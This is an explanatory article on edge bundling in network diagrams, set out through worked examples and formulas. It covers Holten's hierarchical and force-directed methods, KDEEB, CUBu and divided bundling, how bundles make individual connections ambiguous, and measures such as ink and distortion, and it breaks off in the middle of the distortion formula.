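# Edge bundling in network diagrams: the trade-off between overview and following individual edges

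## What is edge bundling, and what problem does it solve?

Edge bundling is a way of redrawing a crowded network diagram so that lines with similar routes run together for part of the way, like loose wires tied into a cable. The lines fan out again at the ends, and the points they connect stay where they were. The diagram looks tidier and makes it easier to see which areas have many connections between them, but individual lines become harder to follow.

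Mapmakers did something similar by hand long before computers. Charles Minard's 1864 map of French wine exports gathers trade flows into thick bands that branch toward their destinations. The computer technique in its present form dates from 2006, when several papers appeared, including one by Danny Holten with a method for bundling thousands of lines at once. *State of the Art in Edge and Trail Bundling Techniques* (Lhuillier, Hurter and Telea, 2017), a survey of the field, treats Holten's paper as the start of modern bundling.

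### Networks and how people draw them

A network, or graph in mathematics, consists of nodes and edges. Nodes stand for things, and each edge joins two nodes and stands for a relation between them. *Task Taxonomy for Graph Visualization* (Lee, Plaisant and colleagues, 2006) lists questions people commonly ask about graphs, with examples from friendship networks, food webs and airline routes. An edge between two friends needs no direction, because friendship normally runs both ways. The edges of a food web are directed, meaning each has a start and an end, because swapping the two would change what eats what. Edges can also be weighted, meaning each carries a number, such as the share of a crow's diet that one food makes up. A path is a chain of edges laid end to end, for example from grass to the rabbit that eats it to the fox that eats the rabbit.

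Most network drawings are node-link diagrams, with a point or box for each node and a line for each edge. Arrowheads or tapering lines can show an edge's direction, and line thickness often shows its weight. The graph determines only which nodes have an edge between them. The person or program making the drawing chooses where to place the nodes and how to route the lines, and edge bundling makes use of that freedom.

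### Why straight lines stop working

Four nodes with an edge between every pair have six edges, which can be drawn without any crossing. A fifth node joined to the other four brings the total to ten edges, and any drawing of them on a flat page has at least one crossing. The number of possible edges among n nodes is n(n − 1)/2, or 45 for ten nodes and 4,950 for a hundred.

Real networks usually have only a fraction of those edges, but that is enough to cause trouble. A theorem from 1982, the Crossing Lemma, sets a minimum on the number of crossings that no arrangement of the nodes can get below. Büngener and Kaufmann (2024), in *Improving the Crossing Lemma by Characterizing Dense 2-Planar and 3-Planar Graphs*, raised that minimum. In their version, a graph with n nodes and m edges, where m is more than 6.77 times n, has at least

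m³ / (27.48 × n²)

crossings. For 100 nodes and 1,000 edges that works out at about 3,639. Since every crossing involves two edges, the average edge takes part in more than seven. If the same 100 nodes have 2,000 edges, the minimum goes up eightfold, to more than 29,000, and the average edge takes part in about 29. An actual drawing will often have more, because the formula describes the best case.

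The resulting mess is called visual clutter, which Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2013) describe in *Edge Bundling in Information Visualization* as too many items crowded into a limited area of screen. The extreme case, a solid tangle with a few readable nodes around the rim, is called a "hairball".

In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested how soon clutter makes ordinary straight-line network diagrams hard to read. They showed 22 people 42 networks of 25 to 175 nodes, highlighted two nodes in each, and asked how many nodes were on the shortest path between them. Participants could answer "unsure". With two edges per node, they were wrong or unsure more than half the time once a network had 100 nodes. With four edges per node that point came at 75 nodes, and with six at 50. On the six-edge networks with 75 nodes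 or more, accuracy was around 17%, which is what random guessing would give. Pupil dilation and most of the brain-activity measures rose with difficulty but fell on the hardest diagrams, and the researchers suspect that people had given up.

The exact thresholds probably do not carry over to other settings. All the participants had a background in computer science, the networks were all generated artificially by a single method, and nobody could click on a node to highlight its neighbours. Still, the thresholds correspond to only 200 or 300 edges, which is a small network by most standards. Lhuillier and colleagues suggest that bundling becomes interesting at tens of thousands of lines, because smaller drawings have too little clutter to need it. That may be right for someone who wants the general shape of a network, but straight lines had already failed for finding a route through it at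 roughly a hundredth of that size.

If a bundled diagram makes a single edge hard to follow, the fair comparison is with the straight-line diagram it replaces. In a dense network, hardly anyone could follow the edge in that diagram either.

### What bundling changes and what it leaves alone

A program can also reduce clutter in a network diagram by hiding the weaker edges or merging a cluster of nodes into one. Both methods show a smaller graph than the one in the data, and a node the reader needs may be missing. Edge bundling keeps every node and edge and changes only the paths of the lines.

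If ten parallel edges run straight across a page and ten more run straight down it, they cross 100 times. Edge bundling pulls each set of ten together until it looks like one thick line, called a bundle, so the reader sees only one crossing. All twenty edges are still there, but those in each bundle now lie on top of each other. Lhuillier and colleagues describe this as trading clutter for overdraw, which means drawing several lines over the same spot.

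They also offer a formal definition, having found none in the dozens of earlier papers. It needs two measurements for any pair of edges p and q. One, κ(p, q), is how dissimilar the edges are. The other, δ, is how far apart their two curves lie on the page. A redrawing B counts as bundling if, for every pair of edges whose dissimilarity is below a chosen limit,

δ(B(p), B(q)) ≪ δ(p, q),

where p and q on the right-hand side are the curves as first drawn. In words, edges that were already alike end up much closer together than they started. The limit is there because forcing unlike edges together would bend the drawing out of all recognition.

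Under this definition, edges must be close together on the page to count as "alike". Other criteria, such as direction or the type of relation, can also be used, but the edges need not have anything to do with each other in the network. Most methods will bundle two lines that run side by side only because of where a layout program placed their ends. The next section explains how particular methods choose which edges to bundle and where to route them.

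The other choice is how tightly to pull the edges together, a setting called bundling strength or, in some papers, tension. Nearly all methods can move an edge any fraction of the way from its straight course to its fully bundled one. If full bundling would shift the middle of an edge by four centimetres, half strength shifts it by two. Zero strength leaves the original straight-line drawing and its clutter. At full strength, the bundles are as thin as the method can make them, and the edges inside are hardest to tell apart.

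Bundling does not change the underlying data, and it usually leaves the nodes in place. Their positions can carry meaning, as Zhou and colleagues note, for instance when the nodes are cities on a map. The main exception to fixed positions is confluent drawing, a stricter technique related to bundling, whose methods usually compute the node positions and the merged lines together.

Whether bending a line does harm depends on what the line represents. An aircraft's recorded track is data along its whole length, so bending it would show the wrong flight path. A line between two pieces of software carries information only at its ends, so bending it is harmless as long as a reader can still tell which ends belong together.

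### Overview tasks and tracing tasks

One of the earliest uses of bundling was in diagrams of software, where the nodes are parts of a program, such as modules, and an edge means that one part calls or otherwise depends on another. These graphs can have hundreds of thousands of nodes and edges. In a smaller example, two developers are looking at a graph whose modules are grouped by package.

One of them is planning to split the program in two and wants to know which packages depend on each other most heavily. This is an overview task, a question about groups or about the diagram as a whole. She can look for the thickest bundle, and a rough answer will do. The other developer is about to change the logging module and wants to know whether the billing module calls it directly. This is a tracing task, which means he has to follow particular edges from end to end, and he needs an exact answer.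 *A Task Taxonomy for Edge and Trail Bundling* (Wallinger and Kobourov, 2026) draws the same contrast for a diagram of software modules, where bundling highlights which groups are strongly connected but makes it harder to check for a direct dependency between two given modules.

Tracing often takes more than one step. Lee and colleagues describe following a path as a repeated search for the next neighbour, and the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If a reader picks the right edge nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting through three steps without a mistake is 0.9³, or about 73%.

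Bundling researchers write far more about overview than about following individual edges. Wallinger and Kobourov reviewed 102 papers and found 444 mentions of tasks that bundling helps or hinders, in 49 of the papers. Of these mentions, 186 concerned bundles, 136 concerned the whole diagram, and 76 concerned individual edges. Only six of those 76 were about checking whether a given connection exists. They found no mention of describing or comparing individual edges.

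Wallinger and Kobourov interpret that last gap as a sign that bundling makes such tasks impractical. This is plausible, but a count of what authors discuss is weak evidence of what readers can do, since someone proposing a new method has reason to emphasize its strengths. Lhuillier and colleagues listed path following among the tasks that some bundling techniques support, but Wallinger and Kobourov think such lists overstate what bundling can do. Experiments with readers are needed to settle the question.

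### The trade-off in its smallest form

An example with four nodes shows how bundling can make individual edges hard to follow. Nodes A and B are on the left of a page and C and D are on the right, with one edge from A to C and another from B to D. When the edges are drawn as separate straight lines, it is clear which nodes are connected. When they are bundled, the lines from A and B merge into one across the middle of the page, then split again towards C and D. A reader who follows the line from A to the fork can't tell whether the edge goes to C or D.

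*Edge-Path Bundling* (Wallinger, Archambault and colleagues, 2021) uses a four-node picture like this one to explain how bundling two unrelated edges can make a network appear to contain connections that it does not.

We can measure the lost information by counting the networks that would produce the same drawing. Suppose the trunk doesn't show how many edges it holds, and every edge connects a node on the left to one on the right. The reader then knows only that each of the four nodes has at least one edge. Seven networks fit that description: two with two edges, four with three edges, and one with all four possible edges. With three nodes on each side, 265 networks fit. Knowing the number of edges helps but does not solve the problem. If the four-node trunk holds exactly two edges, the reader still cannot tell whether they are A–C and B–D or A–D and B–C.

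In all seven networks, the pair on the left is connected to the pair on the right. The drawing therefore loses very little as an overview of the two pairs, but a reader can't tell from it whether A and D are connected. Real bundles are rarely this ambiguous, because colour, gentle curves or a lower bundling strength can leave clues at the fork. A later section covers ambiguity more precisely.

The same problem arises in diagrams of neural networks. To explain how a model produces an output, researchers sometimes draw a circuit graph, a directed network whose nodes are parts or features of the model and whose edges are influences between them. Such a graph can easily have too many edges to read as straight lines. But the explanation may depend on one node influencing another by a particular route, and readers have to trace individual edges to check that.

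## How do hierarchical and force-directed bundling decide where each edge runs?

Danny Holten helped develop the two best-known methods for choosing which edges to bundle and what path they share. Hierarchical edge bundling, from his 2006 paper, relies on a tree that sorts the nodes into groups, much as folders sort computer files. Force-directed edge bundling, which he and Jarke van Wijk published in 2009, needs no tree and treats the edges as springs that attract each other.

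### Routing edges through a tree

The nodes of many networks are also organized into a tree. In a diagram of software, for example, the program is the root, the packages are one level down, and their modules are the leaves. The calls between modules are the edges that need bundling.

Holten's method uses the tree to route the edges. A layout program first gives every part of the tree a place on the page, including the packages and the root. In the popular radial version, the modules sit around a circle, the packages sit further in, and the root is at the centre. To route a call, the bundling program follows the tree up from one module to the lowest group that contains both, then down to the other module. The places along this path become the control points of a B-spline, a smooth curve that starts and ends at the two modules and bends towards the points in between but need not touch them.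 Two edges therefore run together wherever their paths through the tree share a segment, as Zhou and colleagues explain in their survey.

Suppose the program from the earlier example has two packages with two modules each, laid out like this:

| Part of the tree | Level | Position on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Program | root | (6, 8) |
| Finance | package | (3, 2) |
| Utilities | package | (9, 2) |
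| Billing | module in Finance | (0, 0) |
| Invoices | module in Finance | (0, 4) |
| Logging | module in Utilities | (12, 0) |
| Dates | module in Utilities | (12, 4) |

Billing calls logging, and invoices calls dates. Drawn as straight lines, the two calls run parallel, 4 units apart. The tree path for the first call is billing, Finance, program, Utilities, logging, and the path for the second is invoices, Finance, program, Utilities, dates. The paths share their three middle points, which pull both curves the same way.

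Holten changed this path only by leaving out its highest point, the lowest common ancestor of the two ends, which here is the root. If the root stays in, a standard cubic B-spline takes both calls, and every other call between these two packages, through the same point, (6, 5), well above any of the modules. In a program with ten packages, the calls between all 45 pairs of packages would bend towards the root, forming a knot in the middle of the circle in a radial drawing. With the root left out, a call runs more or less directly from its own package to the other one. The middle of the billing call is then at (6, 1.5) and the middle of the invoices call at (6, 2.5), so a small gap remains between them.

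A call between two modules in the same package is a special case because the package is the only point between them. A program has to keep that point, or the edge will be a straight line.

The last step is to relax the curve. Holten called the bundling strength β and let it run from 0 to 1. If an edge has N control points, numbered P₀ to P_N₋₁, each one moves to

P′ᵢ = β · Pᵢ + (1 − β) · [P₀ + (i / (N − 1)) · (P_N₋₁ − P₀)].

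The part in square brackets is where the point would be if all the control points were spaced evenly along the straight line between the two ends. At β = 1 the control points keep their positions from the tree, and at β = 0 the edge is straight. Holten favoured fairly high values and used 0.85 for his large software examples, which is also the default in D3, a widely used charting library.

For the billing call at β = 0.85, the control point at Finance moves from (3, 2) to 0.85 × (3, 2) + 0.15 × (4, 0), which is (3.15, 1.7). The one at Utilities moves from (9, 2) to (8.85, 1.7). After the same calculation for the invoices call, the two curves are 1.45 units apart in the middle, compared with 4 as straight lines and 1 at full strength. The default setting therefore produces most of the bundling that the tree allows, but leaves the curves 0.45 units further apart than full strength would. Whether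 that is enough for a reader to tell them apart depends on the thickness of the lines and the number of edges in the bundle.

Holten also drew long curves more transparent than short ones, because a long curve covers more of the page and would otherwise hide the short curves beneath it. Transparency also helps to show how many edges a bundle holds, since overlapping faint lines add up to a darker one. If each line blocks 20% of what is behind it, five overlapping lines block 67%, ten block 89%, and twenty block 99%, so extra edges beyond about twenty make no visible difference. Making each line more transparent can distinguish larger bundles but leaves a lone edge almost invisible, a problem that van der Zwan, Codreanu and Telea describe in *CUBu* for bundled drawings in general.

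The method takes little computation because the program routes each edge without comparing it with the others. Its main requirement is the tree. Lhuillier and colleagues note that the quality of the result depends visibly on how the layout program arranges that tree, and that most papers give little guidance on which arrangement to choose. In the example, moving the Finance package's point elsewhere on the page would reroute both calls, even though the modules and calls had not changed.

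A friendship network or a map of flights has no ready-made tree. Some researchers have used programs to create one by repeatedly merging the most similar nodes into groups. Holten and van Wijk (2009), in *Force-Directed Edge Bundling for Graph Visualization*, were wary of this approach because different ways of grouping nodes produce different trees, and so different bundles. They saw no obvious way to tell which tree would show the real large-scale patterns, so they worked from the drawing itself.

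### Treating edges as springs

Force-directed bundling starts from a straight-line diagram. The program adds points along each edge, dividing it into short segments, and simulates two kinds of force on these points. The end nodes stay fixed.

Force-directed bundling applies two forces to points along each edge. Springs join each point to its neighbours on the same edge, and each spring pulls until its length is zero, so together they hold the edge straight. The other force is an attraction between edges. The first point on one edge attracts the first point on another, the second attracts the second, and so on. Holten and van Wijk also tried letting every point attract every point on the other edge, but the pictures looked much the same and the calculation took far longer, so they kept to matching pairs.

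For point pᵢ on edge P, the total force is

F(pᵢ) = k_P · [(pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ) + (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ)] + Σ C(P, Q) · (qᵢ − pᵢ) / ‖qᵢ − pᵢ‖²,

where the sum runs over all other edges Q, and qᵢ is the matching point on Q. The original paper prints the forces as plain lengths, but the directions matter, because the springs on the two sides of a point partly cancel out. The attraction has strength C(P, Q) divided by the distance between the two points, so it grows as they get closer. The stiffness k_P equals K divided by the edge's original length times its number of segments. K is a single setting for the whole drawing, and a higher K means stiffer edges and weaker bundling.

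C(P, Q) is a compatibility score between 0 and 1. Holten and van Wijk added it because their first version, which treated all pairs of edges alike, bundled far too much. Raising K did not fix the problem, since it weakened the bundles they wanted along with the ones they did not. The score lets the attraction act strongly on similar edges and barely at all on others. It is the product of four measures:

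- Angle: |cos α|, where α is the angle between the edges. Parallel edges score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0.
- Scale: 2 / (l / min + max / l), where min and max are the lengths of the shorter and longer edge and l is their average. Equal lengths score 1. The purpose is to stop a long edge from dragging a short one far out of shape.
- Position: l / (l + d), where d is the distance between the midpoints. Edges far apart on the page score close to 0.
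- Visibility: a measure of whether the edges lie side by side. The program draws two lines from the ends of Q, at right angles to Q, and finds where they cross the line through P. If m is the distance from the midpoint of P to the middle of that stretch, and w is the width of the stretch, the score is 1 − 2m/w, or 0 if that is negative. It then repeats the calculation with P and Q swapped and keeps the lower result.

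The published scale formula mistakenly multiplies l by the shorter length instead of dividing l by it. For two edges of length 10, the printed version gives 2 / (100 + 1), or about 0.02, while division gives 1, the score the paper states for equal lengths.

Two parallel edges of length 10, side by side and 5 units apart, score 1 for angle and 1 for scale. Their position score is 10 / (10 + 5), or 0.67, and their visibility score is 1 because they are directly opposite each other. Multiplying the four scores gives a total of 1 × 1 × 0.67 × 1 = 0.67. The table shows what happens when the second edge changes.

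| Second edge | Angle | Scale | Position | Visibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units to the side | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Same, but three times as long | 1 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 5 units to the side, slid 2.5 units along | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 5 units to the side, slid 5 units along | 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |

Visibility is the strictest of the four measures. In the bottom row, half of each edge still runs alongside the other, but the score has dropped to zero and the edges do not attract each other. Holten and van Wijk wanted to prevent bundling between edges that are parallel and close but form a skewed parallelogram because one sits well ahead of the other. Lhuillier and colleagues report that later methods mostly omitted this measure because it makes bundles smoother but also looser.

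In the same pair of edges, each edge starts with one movable point at its middle, and the two points are 5 units apart. The attraction between them is 0.67 / 5, or about 0.13. The springs do not resist at first, because on a straight edge they pull equally in opposite directions, but they begin to pull back as the edge bends. With K = 4, the forces balance once each midpoint has moved about 0.4 units, leaving a gap of 4.2. If K is below about 2.1, the forces never balance, because the attraction grows faster than the resistance, and the midpoints would eventually meet. For an isolated pair, a small change in stiffness can therefore determine whether the edges become two slightly bent lines or one merged line. In a real drawing, hundreds of other edges also pull on each edge, and the simulation stops after a fixed number of steps whether or not the forces have balanced.

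### Refining the curve and paying for it

Simulating many points from the start would be slow, so Holten and van Wijk began with a coarse version and refined it over six cycles:

| Cycle | Movable points per edge | Step size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 33 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.01 | 22 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.005 | 15 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0025 | 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.00125 | 7 |

In each step, the program calculates the force on every point and moves the point a small distance in the direction of that force. From one cycle to the next, the number of points doubles, the step size halves, and the number of steps falls by about a third. The early cycles set the broad course of an edge while it has few points, and the later ones smooth it. The steps add up to 136, although the paper gives the total as 141. Holten and van Wijk chose these settings by trial on their own test graphs and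 wrote that other graphs might need different ones.

Comparing edges with each other takes the most computing time. The running time is proportional to N × M² × K, where N is the number of steps, M the number of edges and K, in this formula, the number of points per edge. Doubling the number of edges should therefore make the method four times slower. One test graph, of US airline routes, had 235 nodes and 2,101 edges. That gives 2.2 million pairs of edges and, over the whole schedule, about 1.5 billion pairs of points. The program ignores pairs whose compatibility is below a small threshold, such as 0.05, which often removes half to three-quarters of the work.

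The airline graph took 19 seconds on a 2009 desktop computer. A larger graph of migration within the US, with 9,780 edges, took 80 seconds. That is about four times as long, but the formula predicts almost 22 times. Skipping incompatible pairs probably accounts for some of the difference. Even so, trying another value of K on the larger graph meant waiting more than a minute, and Holten and van Wijk called computing time the method's biggest problem.

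In force-directed bundling, once the program has the fully bundled drawing, it can lower the bundling strength without running the simulation again. It does this by moving every point on an edge back towards the edge's original straight line. The setting for this, s, works in the opposite direction to β in hierarchical bundling, so s = 0 means full bundling and s = 1 means straight lines. A little straightening also spreads each bundle out, and its width then gives a rough idea of how many edges it holds. With no straightening, the program shows this by colouring each pixel according to how many edges pass through it.

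Holten and van Wijk compared their drawings with those of an earlier method, geometry-based edge bundling, which guides edges through a mesh laid over the page. The mesh method was much faster, taking 2.5 seconds for the airline graph, and left cleaner white space between bundles. But it often bent edges sharply, which made it hard to see even roughly where the edges in a bundle began and ended. The springs produced gentler curves and more "webbing", stray edges that belong to no bundle, because the compatibility score leaves an edge alone if nothing nearby resembles it. Holten and van Wijk based the comparison on pictures of two graphs. They did not test readers, and listed such experiments as future work.

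### Bundling by density

Density-based methods bundle edges without comparing them in pairs. *Graph Bundling by Kernel Density Estimation* (Hurter, Ersoy and Telea, 2012) introduced one called KDEEB. It treats the drawing as a landscape whose height at any spot depends on how many lines pass nearby. It cuts each line into short pieces, and each piece raises the ground around it by 1 − (r/h)², where r is the distance from the piece and h is a chosen radius, beyond which the piece has no effect. All the pieces then move uphill, while the end nodes stay fixed. Two parallel lines 5 units apart will move towards the ridge between them if the radius is 8, but stay where they are if it is 4, because neither then raises the ground under the other. The program then smooths the lines, reduces the radius and repeats the process, usually eight to ten times. The ridges get sharper with each round, and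 the lines gather along them.

Because each piece responds only to the landscape, the work grows in proportion to the number of edges rather than to its square. Hurter and colleagues bundled the migration graph in 3.6 seconds on an older graphics card and 1.5 seconds on a newer one. They also dropped the compatibility measures, so the basic version bundles edges according to how densely lines cover each area and doesn't directly use angle or length. A user who wants to keep certain edges apart can sort them into groups beforehand and bundle each group separately.

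CUBu, by van der Zwan and colleagues, uses the same principle but runs entirely on a graphics processor, which can update thousands of points at once. It bundled a graph of nearly 900,000 links between products on Amazon in 152 milliseconds. In their comparison on the airline graph, force-directed bundling took 65 seconds, KDEEB half a second, and CUBu 14 milliseconds. At that speed, a user can adjust the settings and see the result immediately. The main setting is the starting radius, for which they suggest 5% of the drawing's size. A larger radius gives fewer, thicker bundles.

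CUBu can also imitate the look of other methods. Hierarchical bundling, for example, tends to produce hourglass shapes, with lines that fan out at each end and squeeze together in the middle. CUBu gets this effect without using a tree, by letting the middle of each edge move freely and restricting movement near the ends. A reader therefore cannot tell from a bundle's shape whether its edges share a place in a hierarchy or merely passed close to each other on the page.

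### Keeping opposite directions apart

The angle measure in force-directed bundling ignores direction. A flight from New York to Los Angeles and one from Los Angeles to New York are at 180 degrees to each other, and |cos 180°| is 1, so they count as perfectly parallel and can end up in the same bundle. Colouring each line by direction does not solve this, because the colours mix where the lines overlap. Van der Zwan and colleagues give the example of a bundle over Paris, in a map of about 26,000 flights, where mixing produced colours that did not correspond to any direction.

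Divided edge bundling, which David Selassie, Brandon Heller and Jeffrey Heer published in 2011, changes the forces so that edges going in opposite directions settle into separate lanes, while edges going the same way still merge. Opposing edges still attract each other in this method, but each is pulled toward a position slightly to one side of the other. Lhuillier and colleagues describe the effect more simply as repulsion, and one version of CUBu does use repulsion. Another version of CUBu bundles all the edges first, then shifts them about ten pixels left or right depending on their direction. The 2011 method also gives heavier edges more influence and weakens the attraction between edges that are far apart in the network, an idea that later methods take much further.

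Splitting bundles by direction shows whether the links between two areas run one way, the other way or both, which a merged bundle doesn't show. It takes more space because each two-way bundle becomes two, and Lhuillier and colleagues point out that this makes the drawing more cluttered. Splitting doesn't separate the edges within each one-way bundle.

### Similar edges need not be connected

Neither of Holten's methods takes into account how the edges it groups are connected. In the software example, the calls from billing to logging and from invoices to dates have no module in common, but they share a bundle because their ends belong to the same two packages. Both curves would run the same way whether or not a chain of calls led from billing to dates.

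The two parallel edges that scored 0.67 would get the same score if their four ends lay in separate parts of the network with no path between them. Two edges that meet at a node can score much lower. If they leave it at right angles, their angle score is 0, and so is their total score. A different layout of the same network could also put the parallel edges 50 units apart instead of 5, which would lower their score from 0.67 to 0.17.

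Comparing the geometry of edges is still the usual way to choose bundles. *Fast and Faithful Edge Bundling using Spectral Sparsification* (2026) describes force-directed compatibility as geometric and proposes combining such measures with information about the network's structure. According to the manual page for *Generic Edge Bundling*, a feature of yWorks' diagram editor yEd, edges are more compatible if they are closer together or similar in length, and the feature works with the output of any layout program.

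Using closeness to bundle edges is reasonable because nodes that are close together are often related. Many layout programs treat edges as springs that pull their end nodes together, so nodes with many connections between them tend to end up in the same area. Similarly, packages in a well-organized program tend to hold modules that work together. A thick bundle between two areas or packages therefore reflects real structure in the network, even though the bundling method does not measure it. That information comes from the layout or the tree, and it describes groups of nodes rather than single links.

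Bundles drawn from a meaningless layout are also meaningless, but they can look just as convincing. Hurter and colleagues placed nodes at random in a square, drew 100,000 edges between them, and ran KDEEB, which produced smooth, well-separated bundles. They rightly presented this as a sign that the method can tidy very dense drawings. They also noted that the bundles had no meaning because the graph was random, which a reader could not have known from the finished picture alone.

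## Why can a bundle make it impossible to tell which nodes are connected?

A drawing is ambiguous when it fits more than one set of connections. In *Towards Faithful Graph Visualizations*, Nguyen and Eades (2017) took a network drawn with its nodes in a circle, changed almost 10% of the edges, and ran force-directed bundling on both versions. The two bundled drawings were identical, so nobody could tell from the picture which network it showed.

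Nguyen and Eades call a drawing method information faithful if different networks always produce different drawings. Straight lines between nodes on a circle meet that standard, because every pair of nodes has its own line and no line passes through a third node, though people may still have trouble following the lines. To distinguish clutter from lost information, Nguyen and Eades imagine a "picture oracle", a perfect reader who extracts everything a drawing contains. The oracle can find connections that people miss in a cluttered straight-line drawing, but it has to guess at the connections in a fully merged bundle, because different networks can produce the same drawing.

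### Counting the networks behind one trunk

The four-node trunk described earlier could represent any of seven networks. The same kind of count works for a fully merged trunk with any number of sources (k) on the left and targets (m) on the right, as long as every node has at least one edge.

With three sources and three targets, there are nine possible edges. Each target needs at least one source, and there are 2³ − 1 = 7 ways to choose its sources, so the three targets allow 7³ = 343 combinations. Some of these leave a source with no edge. For each source, 3³ = 27 combinations leave it out, so we subtract 3 × 27 = 81. We have then subtracted each of the three single-source combinations twice, so we add 3 back. That leaves 343 − 81 + 3 = 265 combinations in which every source and every target has at least one edge.

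Jovovic (2000), in *Number of 3 X n binary matrices*, gives the general formula:

Σ (−1)ʲ · C(k, j) · (2ᵏ⁻ʲ − 1)ᵐ,

where j runs from 0 to k and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the k sources.

Nguyen and Eades use a simpler estimate, 2 to the power k × m, which lets every possible edge be present or absent. This includes networks in which some nodes have no edges. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Evaluating Edge Bundling Visualization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) calls the estimate a loose upper bound. The exact counts in this table come from *Number of {0,1} n X n matrices* in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

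| Nodes on each side | Possible edges | Simple estimate | Networks that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 512 | 265 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 41,503 |
| 5 | 25 | 33,554,432 | 24,997,921 |

For trunks like these, the estimate is never much more than double the true number, and it gets more accurate as the trunk grows. It is less accurate for lopsided trunks. For example, 282,298,105 networks fit a trunk with three sources and ten targets, which is about a quarter of the estimate.

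We can also measure the loss in yes-or-no questions. Without a drawing, a reader would need nine answers to reconstruct a three-by-three network, one for each possible edge. The trunk leaves 265 possible networks, and choosing among them takes log₂ 265, or about 8.05, answers. It therefore saves the reader about one question in nine. With five nodes on each side, it saves less than half a question out of 25.

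A more serious objection, from Wu and colleagues, is that the simple estimate assumes each edge belongs to exactly one bundle. In many drawings, bundles merge and split, so they are hard to count. In their six-node example, two nodes can appear connected even though they seem to belong to different bundles. Counting each trunk separately would not capture that uncertainty.

### What thickness, colour and spacing add back

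Real bundles usually contain some clues, such as the thickness of the trunk. If the thickness shows that a trunk between three sources and three targets holds exactly three edges, each source and each target must have one edge, which leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible networks. Totals of four, five and six edges help less, leaving 45, 90 and 78 possible networks respectively.

The thickness of the separate strands, where the lines fan out to the nodes, narrows the possibilities further. If the trunk holds five edges and the strands on each side have thicknesses of 2, 2 and 1, only five networks fit, down from 90. But if each of the three nodes on each side has a single edge, all the strands look the same, and all six possible networks still fit. With ten such nodes on each side, 3,628,800 networks fit. Thickness is also an unreliable count if the designer uses it to show the weight of an edge,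 since one heavy edge can then look like two light ones.

Colour works best when every target's strand holds one edge, which is where thickness fails. If each source has its own colour, the strand's colour shows which source connects to that target. When a strand holds several edges, they may cover each other or their colours may blend. Large networks also have more nodes than there are colours a reader can tell apart, so the program has to reuse some.

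Colouring edges by direction is more common. On the US airline graph, Wu and colleagues found it hard to tell from the straight lines whether Miami and Chicago were connected. With force-directed bundling and colour by direction, they could clearly see a blue path between the two cities. This is some evidence for bundling, though it rests on their own reading of one route. Colour by direction helps to separate bundles that cross, but it helps much less inside a bundle, where the edges mostly point the same way and so have nearly the same colour.

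Even a small gap inside the trunk can rule out many possible networks. Suppose the three-by-three trunk divides into two visible lanes, one with a single source and target and the other with two of each. The first lane allows one pattern of connections and the second allows seven, so only 7 of the 265 possible networks remain. Lowering the bundling strength can open such gaps, provided they are wider than the lines on either side.

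### Unrelated edges, passing lines and lost direction

When unrelated edges merge, nodes can look connected when they aren't, which *Edge-Path Bundling* calls independent edge ambiguity. The paper also describes a milder problem, path endpoint ambiguity, in which two nodes are linked through other nodes but the bundle makes the link look direct. If the billing module calls the dates module, which calls logging, a reader might see a direct call from billing to logging. The reader would correctly conclude that a change to logging could affect billing, but would be mistaken about which module to edit.

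A line can also mislead when it runs close to a node it does not connect to. Suppose an edge from A to C passes under node B. The picture looks the same as one with edges from A to B and from B to C. If the lines overlap exactly, five networks could produce this picture: A–C alone, A–C with either or both of the shorter edges, and the two shorter edges without A–C.

An edge can pass under a node it doesn't join even without bundling. In *AmbiguityVis*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2016) describe a program that highlights ambiguous areas of a network drawing on a heatmap. In a straight-line drawing of a neural network with 297 nodes and 2,148 edges, they found nodes lying on two or three edges that didn't connect to them. Bundling can create new cases because it moves the edges. Force-directed bundling, for instance, has no force that pushes an edge away from a node it doesn't join. AmbiguityVis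 lets users drag a node clear of the edges and recalculates its ambiguity scores, but this doesn't help on a map, where the nodes have to stay in place.

A bundle can also hide the direction of edges. In a directed network, two nodes may have an edge one way, an edge the other way, or both. If a trunk between two nodes on the left and two on the right hides direction completely, the number of networks that fit the drawing rises from 7 to 207. Arrowheads at the nodes reduce that number, and it returns to 7 if they show that every edge runs from left to right. Putting opposite directions in separate lanes, as divided edge bundling does, has a similar effect.

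### Why a false route can look as good as a true one

People rarely confuse two straight lines that cross at a wide angle. The Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people group what they see into wholes, explained this by the principle of continuity, the eye's tendency to follow the smoothest path. Switching lines at the crossing would mean turning a corner.

Bundling programs smooth their curves to make the drawing easier to look at, which removes the sharp corners that would have ruled out false routes. Suppose the edges A–C and B–D share a trunk that runs level across the page. A is at the upper left, B at the lower left, C at the upper right and D at the lower right, and all four strands meet the trunk at 30 degrees. The true route from A goes down at 30 degrees, levels out and then rises at 30 degrees to C, turning 60 degrees in total. The false route from A to D goes down, levels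 out and goes down again, which is also 60 degrees of turning. Both routes have the same length and bend gently, so a reader can't tell from their shape whether A is connected to C or D.

Wu and colleagues built the same idea into a program that counts the routes a reader might see between two nodes. It starts at one node and spreads towards the other through neighbouring pixels of a similar colour, rejecting sharp turns. It then groups the accepted pixels and counts the separate ways through. In one example, loosening the limits on colour and angle opened a large enough hole in the accepted area to count as another route. The result therefore depends on how large a bend or change of colour a real reader would follow, which they did not test.

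### Ink, distortion and ambiguity

Researchers who compare bundling methods often use three measures from *Edge-Path Bundling*, and *Fast and Faithful Edge Bundling using Spectral Sparsification* still relied on them in 2026. Researchers calculate all three from the drawing and the data, without testing readers.

**Ink** compares how much of the page the lines cover:

ink = pixels covered after bundling / pixels covered before bundling.

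A value of 0.4 means that the bundled lines cover 40% as many pixels as the straight ones. Lower values mean stronger bundling, although the paper's name for the measure, "ink reduction", suggests the opposite.

**Distortion** is the average detour:

distortion = (1/|E|) · Σ d(u, v) / ‖u − v‖,

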